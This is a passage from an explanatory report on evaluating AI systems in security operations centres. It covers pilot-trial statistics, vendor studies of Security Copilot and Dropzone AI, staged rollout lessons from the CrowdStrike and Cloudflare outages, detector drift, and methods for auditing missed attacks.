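### Eleven out of eleven

Even a pilot with none of these faults may include too few attacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how analysts use a Microsoft phishing agent, with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent caught all 11 and raised no false alarms on the other 82.

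A perfect score on 11 emails is compatible with a fairly high miss rate. If the agent misses a share *m* of all malicious emails, and each email is an independent test, the chance that it catches 11 in a row is (1 − *m*)^11. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)^11 = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24.

At the usual level of confidence, the result therefore cannot rule out that the agent misses almost a quarter of malicious emails. If it had missed one of the 11, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 36%.

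Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples give a better estimate. Bono writes that they put the agent's precision and recall close to 80%. An agent that misses 20% of malicious emails will still catch all 11 in a test of 11 about 9% of the time. If twelve companies each ran that test, one of them would probably see a perfect score, and that company would be the most likely to appear in a vendor's case study.

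The bound shrinks slowly as the number of attacks grows.

| Malicious emails in the trial, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If malicious emails were as common as in Bono's sample, a company would need about 500 reported emails to get 59 malicious ones and about 2,500 to get 299, and experts would have to judge every reported email. The calculation also assumes that the emails in the trial are typical of those the agent will face later. If eight of the 11 malicious emails came from the same phishing campaign, they would be closer to one test than to eight.

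Comparing two groups takes even more cases. If the Lisbon company assigns its 400 alerts by coin toss for a month, each group will contain about 20 real attacks. Suppose analysts miss two of the 20 with the agent and four of the 20 without it. The miss rate has halved, but if the six misses had fallen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about two-thirds of the time. The same pilot would give about 200 case times in each group, which is enough to detect a large change in speed. A pilot of ordinary size can therefore show fairly well whether an AI system saves time, but not whether it reduces missed attacks. Replayed attacks and staged mock attacks can add cases, although the mock ones will include only what their designers think of.

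### Microsoft's comparison of live organisations

A vendor can collect far more cases than any single customer. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied Security Copilot using Microsoft Defender records from March to August 2024. Security Copilot was an early language-model assistant that summarised cases, explained malicious scripts and wrote log queries. Today's agents do much more of an investigation themselves, so the study is now mainly of interest for its method.

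The researchers compared 89 organisations that had started using Copilot with 88 that had not. They estimated each organisation's probability of adopting Copilot from its industry, country, type and number of Microsoft security licences, and matched each adopter with the non-adopter whose probability was closest. Two adopters were matched with the same non-adopter. Together the organisations supplied 95,522 cases.

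The study then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. Before adoption, the mean time to resolution was 58 minutes among adopters and 53 among non-adopters. By the third month, it had fallen to 52 minutes among non-adopters, a drop of about 2%. Without Copilot, the adopters' mean would have been about 57 minutes if it had fallen by the same percentage. The estimated effect is the difference between this figure and their actual mean. The model also adjusts for features of each case, such as its severity and number of alerts.

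| Time since adoption | Estimated change in time to resolution | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 3.01% longer | 0.82 |
| Second month | 12.93% shorter | 0.40 |
| Third month or later | 30.13% shorter | 0.0487 |

A reduction of 30.13% would bring the adopters' 57 minutes down to about 40. But the p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from almost no reduction to about 51%. The first two months showed no significant change. Bono and colleagues plausibly suggest that organisations needed time to learn the tool, but acknowledge that their analysis does not rule out other reasons. In most of their alternative analyses, the estimate stayed near 30% but was significant only at the looser 10% level. When they removed the minimum length for a case, it fell to 22.6% and was not significant.

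Organisations also chose for themselves whether to adopt Copilot. Matching can balance the two groups on industry or licences, but not on factors missing from Microsoft's records. The researchers give the example of a SOC that buys Copilot because its budget has grown. If it also hires analysts and pays for training, its times may fall for those reasons, but difference-in-differences will attribute the whole fall to Copilot. They add that the organisations willing to pay for Copilot probably stood to gain most from it, so others should expect a smaller benefit even if the estimate is right for adopters.

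The study excluded cases that took more than 12 hours to resolve, because shift changes and new priorities can prolong them for reasons unrelated to Copilot. This removes noise, but it probably also removes many of the most serious attacks. It could also bias the result in either direction. A case that Copilot cut from 14 hours to 11 would enter the sample and raise the adopters' mean, while a case that Copilot's mistakes stretched from 10 hours to 14 would drop out and lower it. With a two-day limit, the estimate was 31.84%, so the exact cut-off made little difference, but longer cases were still excluded.

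The model also measures proportional change, so cutting a ten-minute case to seven minutes counts as much as cutting a ten-hour case to seven hours. Faster dismissal of false alarms could therefore account for most of the result. The study did not measure whether the verdicts were correct, and it left out the time each case waited before an analyst opened it. Microsoft's marketing nevertheless presents the finding as a demonstrated 30% reduction and "a sustained improvement that minimizes adversary dwell time", meaning how long an attacker spends inside a network. The study did not measure dwell time, and one significant estimate at the end of a six-month window does not show that an improvement lasts.

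*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, covered 378 adopters but did not test time to resolution again. It found that adoption was associated with 22.88% fewer alerts per case, 68.44% fewer reopened cases and 18.38% faster classification of alerts about possible data leaks. Several of these results were no longer statistically significant in further checks, and the adopters were again self-selected. The measures are also ambiguous. For example, analysts may reopen fewer cases because they resolved more of them correctly the first time, or because they trust the AI's summary and do not look again.

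### A randomised benchmark with two alerts

Random assignment removes the problem of self-selection. In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 participants with varying levels of security experience to work with or without an AI investigation platform made by Dropzone AI. Each participant investigated two simulated alerts in July or August 2025, one about access to a storage area in Amazon's cloud and the other about a series of failed logins to Microsoft's Entra identity service. The control group used two standard security products, Amazon GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel.

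In the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), participants with AI finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster. On the storage alert, 97% of them reached the right conclusion, compared with 68% of the control group. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The widely quoted claim that AI made analysts "22–29% more accurate" therefore refers to percentage points, and the Alliance's press release attaches the two numbers to the wrong alerts. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives the control group's scores as 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The Alliance's figures are more likely to be right because they match its headline, but a buyer should check them against the full report.

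The Alliance also scored how many of seven expected steps each participant covered. This score fell by 29% from the first alert to the second in the control group and by 16% in the AI group. The Alliance interprets the smaller drop as resistance to fatigue, but the two alerts were different, and the second may have been harder to investigate thoroughly without the AI.

The benchmark had 148 participants, enough to show a fair amount about how analysts differ, but its two alerts show little about how alerts differ. Both alerts seem to have called for further action. If so, a participant who escalated everything would have scored 100%, and the benchmark cannot show whether the AI leads analysts to escalate harmless alerts. It also does not show how participants would have coped with a wrong answer from the AI. The two groups gave similar confidence ratings, 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although by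 the Alliance's accuracy figures one group was wrong about a third of the time and the other was nearly always right. The similar ratings therefore do not support Virtualization Review's interpretation that the AI group did not rely on the AI too much.

Dropzone AI, a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance, supported the study. The Alliance states that its own analysts interpreted the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content, although the press release names Dropzone alongside the Alliance and quotes Dropzone's chief executive. Dropzone has since told customers that the study proves "measurable benefits in real-world scenarios", which is wrong because the scenarios were simulated.

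An earlier randomised trial by Microsoft found an effect in the same direction. In it, 147 security professionals worked on a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud, and those with Copilot were 22% faster and 7% more accurate. Two vendors' products have now improved both speed and accuracy under random assignment, which is reasonably good evidence that AI can help analysts with alerts like these. The size of the benefit in a working SOC is much less certain.

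### The missing comparison

None of these trials of AI tools compares organisations that piloted a tool with organisations that deployed the same tool straight away, so they do not show that piloting prevents harm. A pilot can prevent harm only if it leads an organisation to reject, delay or change something it would otherwise have deployed. Nobody appears to have published how often that happens, or how often organisations reject a good tool because of a few unlucky cases in a pilot. When the tool works, a pilot also makes the rest of the SOC wait for it.

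A vendor could test whether pilots help by randomly assigning willing customers either to a fixed-length pilot or to immediate use with the same training. It could then compare wrongful lockouts, missed mock attacks and the number of customers who later had to restrict the tool. These events are common enough to count in a moderately sized study, but detecting a difference in actual incidents would take far more organisations.

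## Staged rollout and rollback

A pilot tests one version of a system, but security tools keep changing after the pilot ends. Vendors release new detection rules several times a day, replace models and change agents' permissions, and a mistake in any of these can reach every machine within minutes. In a staged rollout, the vendor or the security team releases a change to successively larger groups of machines or users, with a check before each step. If a check fails, they roll back to the previous version.

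### One percent first

If a company with 100,000 machines sends an update to 1% of them first, a fault that shows before the next step reaches only 1,000 machines instead of all 100,000. This limits the harm even from kinds of fault that nobody had imagined, whereas a laboratory test mostly catches faults that somebody thought to test for.

CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), written with the FBI and the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends that vendors try an update on their own staff, then on a small "canary" group of customers or systems, and then gradually on the rest. The team chooses health signals in advance, such as crashes or failed logins, and sets a limit for each, which has to allow for normal failures. For example, if one machine in 1,000 crashes on a normal day, a first group of 1,000 machines will have two or more crashes on about a quarter of normal days. Two crashes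 after an update therefore mean little, but twelve would be a clear reason to stop.

An automatic breaker halts the rollout when a signal passes its limit, which saves the minutes a person would need to notice and decide. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, releases its software this way. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), each new version goes first to employees and then to customers on the free plan, and the system can reverse a release without human help.

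The waiting time between stages matters as much as the size of the first group. Suppose the company widens the release from 1% of its machines to 10%, 50% and then 100% at one-hour intervals.

| Time until the fault shows | Machines that already have the update |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,000 |
| 90 minutes | 10,000 |
| 2.5 hours | 50,000 |
| More than 3 hours | 100,000 |

### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

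The security company CrowdStrike protects computers with a program called the Falcon sensor. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code fairly rarely, but in 2024 it also released 10 to 12 updates a day of "Rapid Response Content", configuration data that describes suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for.

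CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a template that defined 21 fields when the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The template was introduced with a new sensor version in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. A content update could fill each field with a specific pattern or with a wildcard, which matches anything. As long as the 21st field held a wildcard, the sensor did not try to read the missing value.

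Every automated test had a wildcard in that field, and so did the first four updates that used the template, in March and April, all of which worked. The Content Validator, which checked new content before release, missed the problem because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the earlier successes and trust in the validator among the company's reasons for going ahead with the next release.

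That release went out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and put a specific pattern in the 21st field. Sensors tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran important services. ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage* reports that the outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and retailers.

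Withdrawing the update protected machines that had been offline, but it did not repair those that had crashed. Many crashed again at each restart before they could download a corrected file, and technicians had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By 29 July about 99% of its Windows sensors were online, but that figure includes sensors on machines that had never crashed.

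CrowdStrike already released new sensor code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates bypassed both the staging and the version choice, so a customer on an older version could still receive the faulty file if that version was 7.11 or later. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told Congress that the company had sent the update to all customers in one session. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024), he names phased release as the primary change since then.

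CrowdStrike now sends content to its own systems first, then to customers who volunteer as early adopters, and then to general release, according to TechTarget. Customers can also wait longer or decline an update. CrowdStrike's engineers collect data from each group during "bake-in time" before they move to the next. They also corrected the miscount, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it, and added tests with a specific pattern in every field.

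Staging would very probably have contained this fault, because machines crashed soon after receiving the file and the crashes were impossible to miss. But 1% of the affected machines is still 85,000, so the internal group is especially important for a vendor of this size.

### From a faulty file to a faulty agent

The outage came from a content update to a security product, not an AI model error. CrowdStrike describes the content as "separate and distinct" from the sensor's AI, and Meyers testified that AI made no decision in the release.

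An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 involved a system closer to defensive AI. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score every request for signs that it came from a program rather than a person. According to Cloudflare (2025), the model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new attacks. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the total past 200, the most that the software reading the file could handle. The software failed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

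Cloudflare's gradual rollout of the database change made the fault harder to find. Only the updated parts of the database produced a bad file, so the network failed and recovered as good and bad files alternated. Staff suspected an attack, particularly when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page coincidentally went down at the same time. They stopped the bad files and restored an earlier good one about three hours after the errors began. Cloudflare had staged the database change but not the release of the resulting file, which reached every machine without passing any check.

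This case shows that data for a model needs the same staging as code. An agent's instructions, permissions and action thresholds should be staged the same way, since a one-line change to any of them can alter its behaviour everywhere. Because the model made no wrong decision here, the case doesn't show what happens when an AI system makes one on many machines.

A staged rollout may still miss an agent's mistakes, because they depend on the case the agent is handling. The CrowdStrike file crashed machines in the same way everywhere, so releasing it to a small group first would have exposed the fault. But a new version of a containment agent might mistake the month-end accounting run for data theft. If the company releases it to a small group on the 10th, sees no problem for two days and gives it to everyone on the 12th, the agent will cut every computer in the finance department off from the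 network on the 31st.

The company could limit the damage from a mistake by letting the agent isolate at most 20 machines an hour, after which it must stop and call a person. The limit applies whatever caused the mistake and however long ago the release was. It would also slow the response to a real attack that hits 500 machines at once, so the analyst on duty needs a quick way to raise it.

### Faults that a small group does not reveal

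The accounting example is a slow fault, but other faults show no obvious symptom. On the older part of Cloudflare's network, the bad file caused no error pages. The software gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots blocked real visitors too.

Microsoft's email service has had similar trouble. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* describes a two-day episode in April 2025, which Microsoft blamed on a machine-learning model. According to Digitpatrox, a model began sending legitimate messages from Gmail accounts to the junk folder on 25 April, and Microsoft reported on 1 May that it had reverted to the previous model. Misfiling an email doesn't cause a crash, so a team that monitored only crashes and error rates during a rollout would approve such a model. It would be better to compare how often users in the first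 rollout group and all other users retrieve messages from the junk folder.

A detector that has started missing attacks is even harder to spot, because it raises fewer alerts and may look like an improvement. The team can run mock attacks on machines in the first group and halt the rollout if the detector misses them.

Rare faults can escape by luck. If an update crashes one machine in 5,000, it will crash about 20 of the company's 100,000. The chance that a random first group of 1,000 includes at least one of them is

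1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 18%.

Often the affected machines also have something in common, such as an old version of Windows that runs on hospital scanners but not on office laptops. A first group made up only of laptops would then never show the fault. Microsoft advises customers to put lower-value machines in the earlier groups, which limits the damage from a bad update but makes it more likely that the early groups will miss such a fault. For one of its early channels, Microsoft suggests a small but representative sample of about 10% of machines. A hospital could limit the damage and still catch some of these faults by adding a spare scanner computer to the first group.

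### Undoing a release and undoing its effects

Rollback restores the old software, but it does not necessarily undo the changes the new software made. If an agent wrongly blocks an internet address, an analyst can delete the rule and traffic resumes. If it wrongly deletes a database, somebody has to restore it from a backup, and a backup from midnight will not include the morning's orders. An isolated laptop is easy to reconnect if it can still receive commands from the security team, but otherwise somebody has to find it and reconnect it in person.

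Quarantine disables a suspicious item without deleting it, which makes the action reversible. In spring 2026, Microsoft's Defender antivirus wrongly quarantined two DigiCert root certificates, which computers use to check that websites and programs are genuine. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that a later update restored them.

The tools for undoing a change can also fail. In February 2026 Microsoft's email service quarantined legitimate messages, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that Microsoft had to fix a fault in the unblocking process before it could release them. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, when staff used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule, for the first time on a particular type of rule and exposed an old bug. According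 to Cloudflare (2025), the change spread within seconds and for about 25 minutes broke sites that accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic.

A team should therefore rehearse a rollback before it needs one. CISA recommends checking that a rollback has worked and guarding against data loss, with extra care where the process cannot be automated. Microsoft warns customers to be cautious about rolling back an update on a large group of devices, since the rollback is itself another change to all of them. Staff also need to be able to reach their tools during an outage. In both Cloudflare outages, the company's own security controls kept staff from tools they needed. Cloudflare has since set up emergency access to 18 important services and practised using it in April 2026 with more than 200 staff.

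A machine that cannot start needs a repair that works without the normal operating system. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes a recovery feature that can fetch a fix before Windows loads. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a sensor that detects repeated crashes and automatically moves the machine into a safe mode.

### Delay against damage

A staged rollout leaves most machines without the update for a while, which is dangerous if attackers are already exploiting the flaw it addresses. CISA notes that attackers study patches to learn what they fix, so once 1% of machines have a patch, attackers can use it to work out how to attack the rest. Cloudflare's December outage began with an attempt to protect customers quickly from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

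A rough calculation shows when the delay is worth it. Let *q* be the chance that an update is faulty, *N* the number of machines and *n* the size of the first group, and assume that the fault shows in that group. Let *A* be the number of extra machines that attackers compromise because of the wait, and *k* the harm of one compromised machine relative to one crashed machine. Staging causes less expected harm than immediate release when

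*q*(*N* − *n*) > *kA*.

Suppose one update in 1,000 is faulty and a compromised machine is ten times as bad as a crashed one. With 100,000 machines and a first group of 1,000, staging prevents 99 crashes on average, so it is better than immediate release if fewer than ten machines are compromised during the wait. If an attack compromises four unprotected machines an hour, a day-long rollout would do more harm than immediate release, but an hour-long one would do less. Better testing strengthens the case for releasing quickly. If stricter tests cut the chance of a fault to one in 10,000, staging prevents only 9.9 crashes on average, and a single machine compromised during the wait is enough to outweigh that benefit.

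Meyers testified that CrowdStrike had gone a decade without such an incident. At 11 content updates a day, that is about 40,000 updates. If one in 40,000 crashes 8.5 million machines, the average is about 210 crashed machines per update. The true rate is uncertain, since CrowdStrike may have released fewer updates in earlier years, but by this estimate sending a typical update to everyone at once would have to prevent quite a lot of harm to be worthwhile. CrowdStrike intended the 19 July update to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by an hour would probably have done little harm.

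Averages also leave out how harms combine. A hospital can work around ten crashed computers, but if all its computers crash at once, it has nothing to fall back on and too few technicians to fix them. This favours a staged rollout. However, one compromised machine can give an attacker access to the whole network, which is a reason to roll out quickly.

Vendors can reduce the conflict by using separate release tracks. Microsoft releases Defender's software and driver updates monthly, in stages, after weeks of testing. Detection updates may go out several times a day, but Microsoft keeps them out of the kernel so that a mistake is less likely to crash the whole machine. These updates also roll out gradually, but over a much shorter period. Updates on the fast track are more limited in what they can change. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be an urgent release that can temporarily block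 an address but cannot delete files or grant new permissions.

Faults still get through. For example, a detection update removed the DigiCert certificates. SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved* reports that a bug in August 2026 made Defender's scans crash and that some users reinstalled Windows. Microsoft fixed both problems with further detection updates, so releasing these updates quickly can also shorten the time a fault lasts.

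Customers who can choose their own schedule face the same trade-off. Microsoft offers a 48-hour delay for critical environments, and CrowdStrike lets customers set different schedules for test machines and important servers. Government Technology notes that customers who wait also go without timely protection. Waiting helps only if someone else runs the update first and reports what goes wrong. If every hospital waits 48 hours, a fault that affects only hospital equipment will appear in all of them on the third day.

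Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary" and now releases most internal configuration changes in stages. It expects that a repeat of the November fault would reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This prediction is based on the design and is plausible for a fault that produces error pages within minutes. It is less reassuring for a model that gives wrong scores without visible errors.

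## Monitoring performance after deployment

A staged rollout can catch a fault in a new release, but an AI system can also get worse months later, even if nobody at the company has changed anything. The SOC may not notice, because the most harmful mistakes are attacks that the system dismissed and nobody checked again.

### Why accuracy changes

A detector's performance often drifts because attackers change their methods. Some malware contacts its controllers by generating long lists of domain names and trying one after another, so defenders cannot stop it just by blocking a fixed address. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) found in *DRIFT* that newer generated names, such as "vutotoid", are often pronounceable and harder to tell from real ones. Legitimate names change too. About a third of the entries on a list of the million most popular domains are new each year. The researchers' detector mistook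 one legitimate name, "jgpnis", short for the public transport service of Niš in Serbia, for a malicious one.

The systems that the AI monitors also change. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), an anomaly detector for an industrial testbed produced three or four false alarms an hour on data from 2017. After it was retrained on the 2017 data and tested on data from 2019, false alarms stayed under control, but it could no longer find the anomalies, probably because the testbed's configuration had changed.

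If the AI runs on a vendor's language model, the vendor can replace that model. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports a test on 35 alerts, five of them real attacks, in which GPT-5 scored 97.1% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 51.4%. The counts imply that both models caught four of the five attacks, and that GPT-4o-mini mistook 16 of the 30 harmless alerts for attacks. A SOC whose vendor switched from GPT-5 to GPT-4o-mini to save money would notice the many false alarms within hours.

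An ordinary update is harder to judge. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates on six benchmarks, including mathematics and coding tests. An update could raise a model's average accuracy yet make it fail questions that the old version had answered correctly, and no single signal predicted which ones. Vendors may also change a service without announcing it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which code from one model passed every check one day and failed one check the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change, although a language model's output also varies by chance.

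Even a short edit to a prompt can make an AI system perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic told its coding assistant to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Two changes in March had already made the assistant worse. Users' complaints exposed the problems, which Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce at first. Programmers soon notice bad code, but security teams cannot rely on complaints in the same way because nobody complains when a security agent wrongly dismisses an attack.

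Finally, the AI can learn from its own mistakes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "model feedback loop" for cases in which a model's training or test data depend on its earlier predictions. If the agent in Lisbon wrongly dismisses the Singapore sign-in and the SOC adds the closed case to its training data as a harmless example, the next version will be more likely to dismiss similar sign-ins. A test on the same records will score those dismissals as correct. An analyst's approval breaks the loop only if the analyst has checked the evidence independently.

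The security company Sophos runs a model that predicts which alerts its analysts would investigate and closes most of the others. In one six-month data set, the model had closed 728,834 of 1.2 million alerts. If Sophos had trained the next version on all of them, the model would have labelled about 61% of the examples itself. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) explains that the company removes these alerts from the training data and sends analysts a sample of the alerts the model would otherwise have closed. The model can still repeat the analysts' errors because it bases its predictions on how they have recently handled similar alerts. Their decisions reach it within five minutes, so it adapts quickly to a new threat but also to a wrong verdict.

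### How far detectors have declined

The largest recent measurement concerns Android malware. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four kinds of detector on the 2013 and 2014 apps and tested them on apps from later years without retraining. The table gives results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 100%.

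| Test data | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 and December 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 97.5% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 59.5% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 47.2% |

The detector missed far more malware as it aged, but it also flagged fewer harmless apps, so a team that tracked only false alarms would have thought it was improving. Yearly results varied widely around the averages, and few companies would leave a detector untouched for a decade, so these figures show the effect of neglect more than the usual rate of decline.

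Regular retraining helps less than one might expect. Lee and colleagues tested three existing detectors of malware-generated domain names on data from 2017 to 2025, which included 149 million distinct malicious names and 49 million legitimate ones. Misses and false alarms rose as the training data aged. Detectors trained on data from 2023 performed well at first but got worse quickly over the next one or two years.

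Phishing detectors have declined more slowly in some tests. In *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), the best of three classifiers detected 86.3% of phishing in data from 2016, 83.1% in 2019 data and 78.4% in 2021 data. Those data predate the widespread use of language models to write phishing messages. *SoK* (2025) reports that nine of ten detectors did worse on messages written by language models than on those written by people, although the two sets also differed in other ways. Some attacks change little. In *PhishingHook* (2025), detectors of fraudulent programs on the Ethereum blockchain, trained on examples from October 2023 to January 2024, lost only a little accuracy between February and October 2024.

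A detector can also fail within days. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that three versions of an intrusion detector, trained on traffic from Monday to Thursday, caught only 8–18% of the attacks in 703,000 network connections from Friday. Two of the versions still ranked attacks above harmless traffic fairly well (about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the scores they gave attacks had fallen below the fixed threshold for raising an alert. Lowering the threshold for those two would have caught some of the missed attacks without retraining, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

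An average can hide such a failure. *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026) follows a detector through three successive periods. Its score for telling attacks from normal traffic rose from 0.773 to 0.908, but its score for identifying reconnaissance, in which an attacker explores a network before striking, fell from 0.458 to 0.093. A SOC therefore needs separate figures for each type of attack.

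All of these results come from recorded data for which the researchers already knew the correct answers. A working SOC has to assess its AI's performance without those answers.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, 1% of them malicious, and an AI system either passes each alert to analysts or closes it. The system passes on 90% of the malicious alerts (its recall, *r*) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate, *f*). Analysts receive 90 of the 100 malicious alerts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. The formula from the sign-in example, *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)), gives the same result, with *π* as the malicious share. The table below keeps *r* and *f* fixed and varies *π*.

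| Malicious share of alerts | Malicious alerts passed on per day | Harmless alerts passed on per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | about 500 | 0.2% |

Axelsson worked out this problem for intrusion detection about two decades ago. The bottom row may be the most realistic. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

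Precision is easy to track because analysts judge every alert they receive, but it is a poor warning of missed attacks. If recall in the example falls from 90% to 70%, precision falls only from 15.4% to 12.4%. The number of alerts reaching analysts falls from 585 to 565, a change that could easily be chance. Precision would fall by the same amount if the AI stayed the same and the malicious share dropped from 1% to 0.78%.

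Tsegai and colleagues point out that the missed attacks are among the closed alerts, which may get no further review. The SOC may learn of a miss only when the attacker does visible damage, and that can take a long time. *CORTEX* (2025) cites IBM's estimate that organisations need 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

### Auditing closed alerts

To find misses sooner, the SOC can pick 200 closed alerts at random every day and have analysts investigate them from the start, without seeing the AI's verdict or reasoning. Assume for simplicity that each malicious alert is a separate attack. At 90% recall, the day's 9,415 closed alerts include 10 missed attacks, so the audit finds an average of

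200 × 10 / 9,415 ≈ 0.21

missed attacks a day, or about one every five days. If recall falls to 70%, there are 30 missed attacks among 9,435 closed alerts, and the average rises to 0.64 a day. The audit will now find one roughly every day and a half.

The number of misses has tripled, but a few days of audits cannot show this reliably. By chance, a daily audit will sometimes find two misses when the system is healthy and will often find none when it is failing. The next table gives, for three periods, the number of misses found at which the SOC could raise the alarm with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

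| Length of audit | Average finds at 90% recall | Average finds at 70% recall | Sound the alarm at | Chance of catching the fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 finds | 46% |
| 14 days | 3.0 | 8.9 | 7 finds | 78% |
| 21 days | 4.5 | 13.4 | 9 finds | 92% |

In 14 days the weaker system misses 280 more attacks than the healthy one would. The table also assumes that auditors recognise every attack they look at. If they recognise only half, they need about twice as long to reach the same answer.

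By checking 1,000 alerts a day instead of 200, the SOC would learn in about three days what would otherwise take two weeks. But if each alert takes five minutes to check, 200 alerts take about 17 hours of work and 1,000 take 83, which is more than ten analysts can do in an eight-hour day. Few SOCs that bought AI to save analysts' time could spare that many hours. If only 0.01% of alerts are malicious, a daily audit of 200 is nearly useless, because at 90% recall it would find one missed attack about every 475 days.

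The SOC can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling some kinds of alert at a higher rate than others. Sophos draws equal numbers from each category, so that rare types get as much attention as common ones. A SOC could also check more of the alerts that the AI nearly escalated, or those where a miss would do the most harm. It then has to weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. If auditors check 20 of 5,000 closed alerts in one category and 20 of 50 in another, each miss they find counts as 250 misses in the larger category and 2.5 in the smaller.

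### Planted attacks, replays and reopened cases

The SOC can stage its own attacks instead of waiting for real ones. Staff or an outside team imitate a real technique, such as signing in with a stolen password, on test accounts and machines where it can do no harm. Because they know which alerts are malicious, they can measure recall directly. If they stage 50 attacks, a system with 90% recall will miss five on average, and one with 70% recall will miss 15. If the SOC treats ten or more misses as a sign that recall has fallen, it has a 96% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 70% and about a 2% chance of a false alarm. Two weeks of random audits are less reliable and require analysts to check 2,800 alerts.

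But if criminals invent a technique that the testers don't know, recall on the planted attacks may stay at 90% while recall on real ones falls. The AI may also learn to recognise the tests, for example because they always use the same account, so testers should vary such details and keep the results out of the training data. If an agent can isolate computers or lock accounts, the SOC needs to make sure the agent cannot cut off real users during a test.

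Teams should replay known cases after changing the model or prompt. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompt or the documents it draws on change, then comparing the new outputs with the old. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of cases in which the two versions choose different outcomes. Suppose a SOC replays 500 cases, 100 of them attacks. The old version caught 90 attacks and the new one catches 92, but the new version misses five that the old one caught and catches seven that the old one missed. If no other verdicts changed, the measure is 12 out of 500, or 2.4%. Analysts should look at those 12 cases before approving the update, because the five new misses might all involve the same kind of attack, such as the use of stolen passwords.

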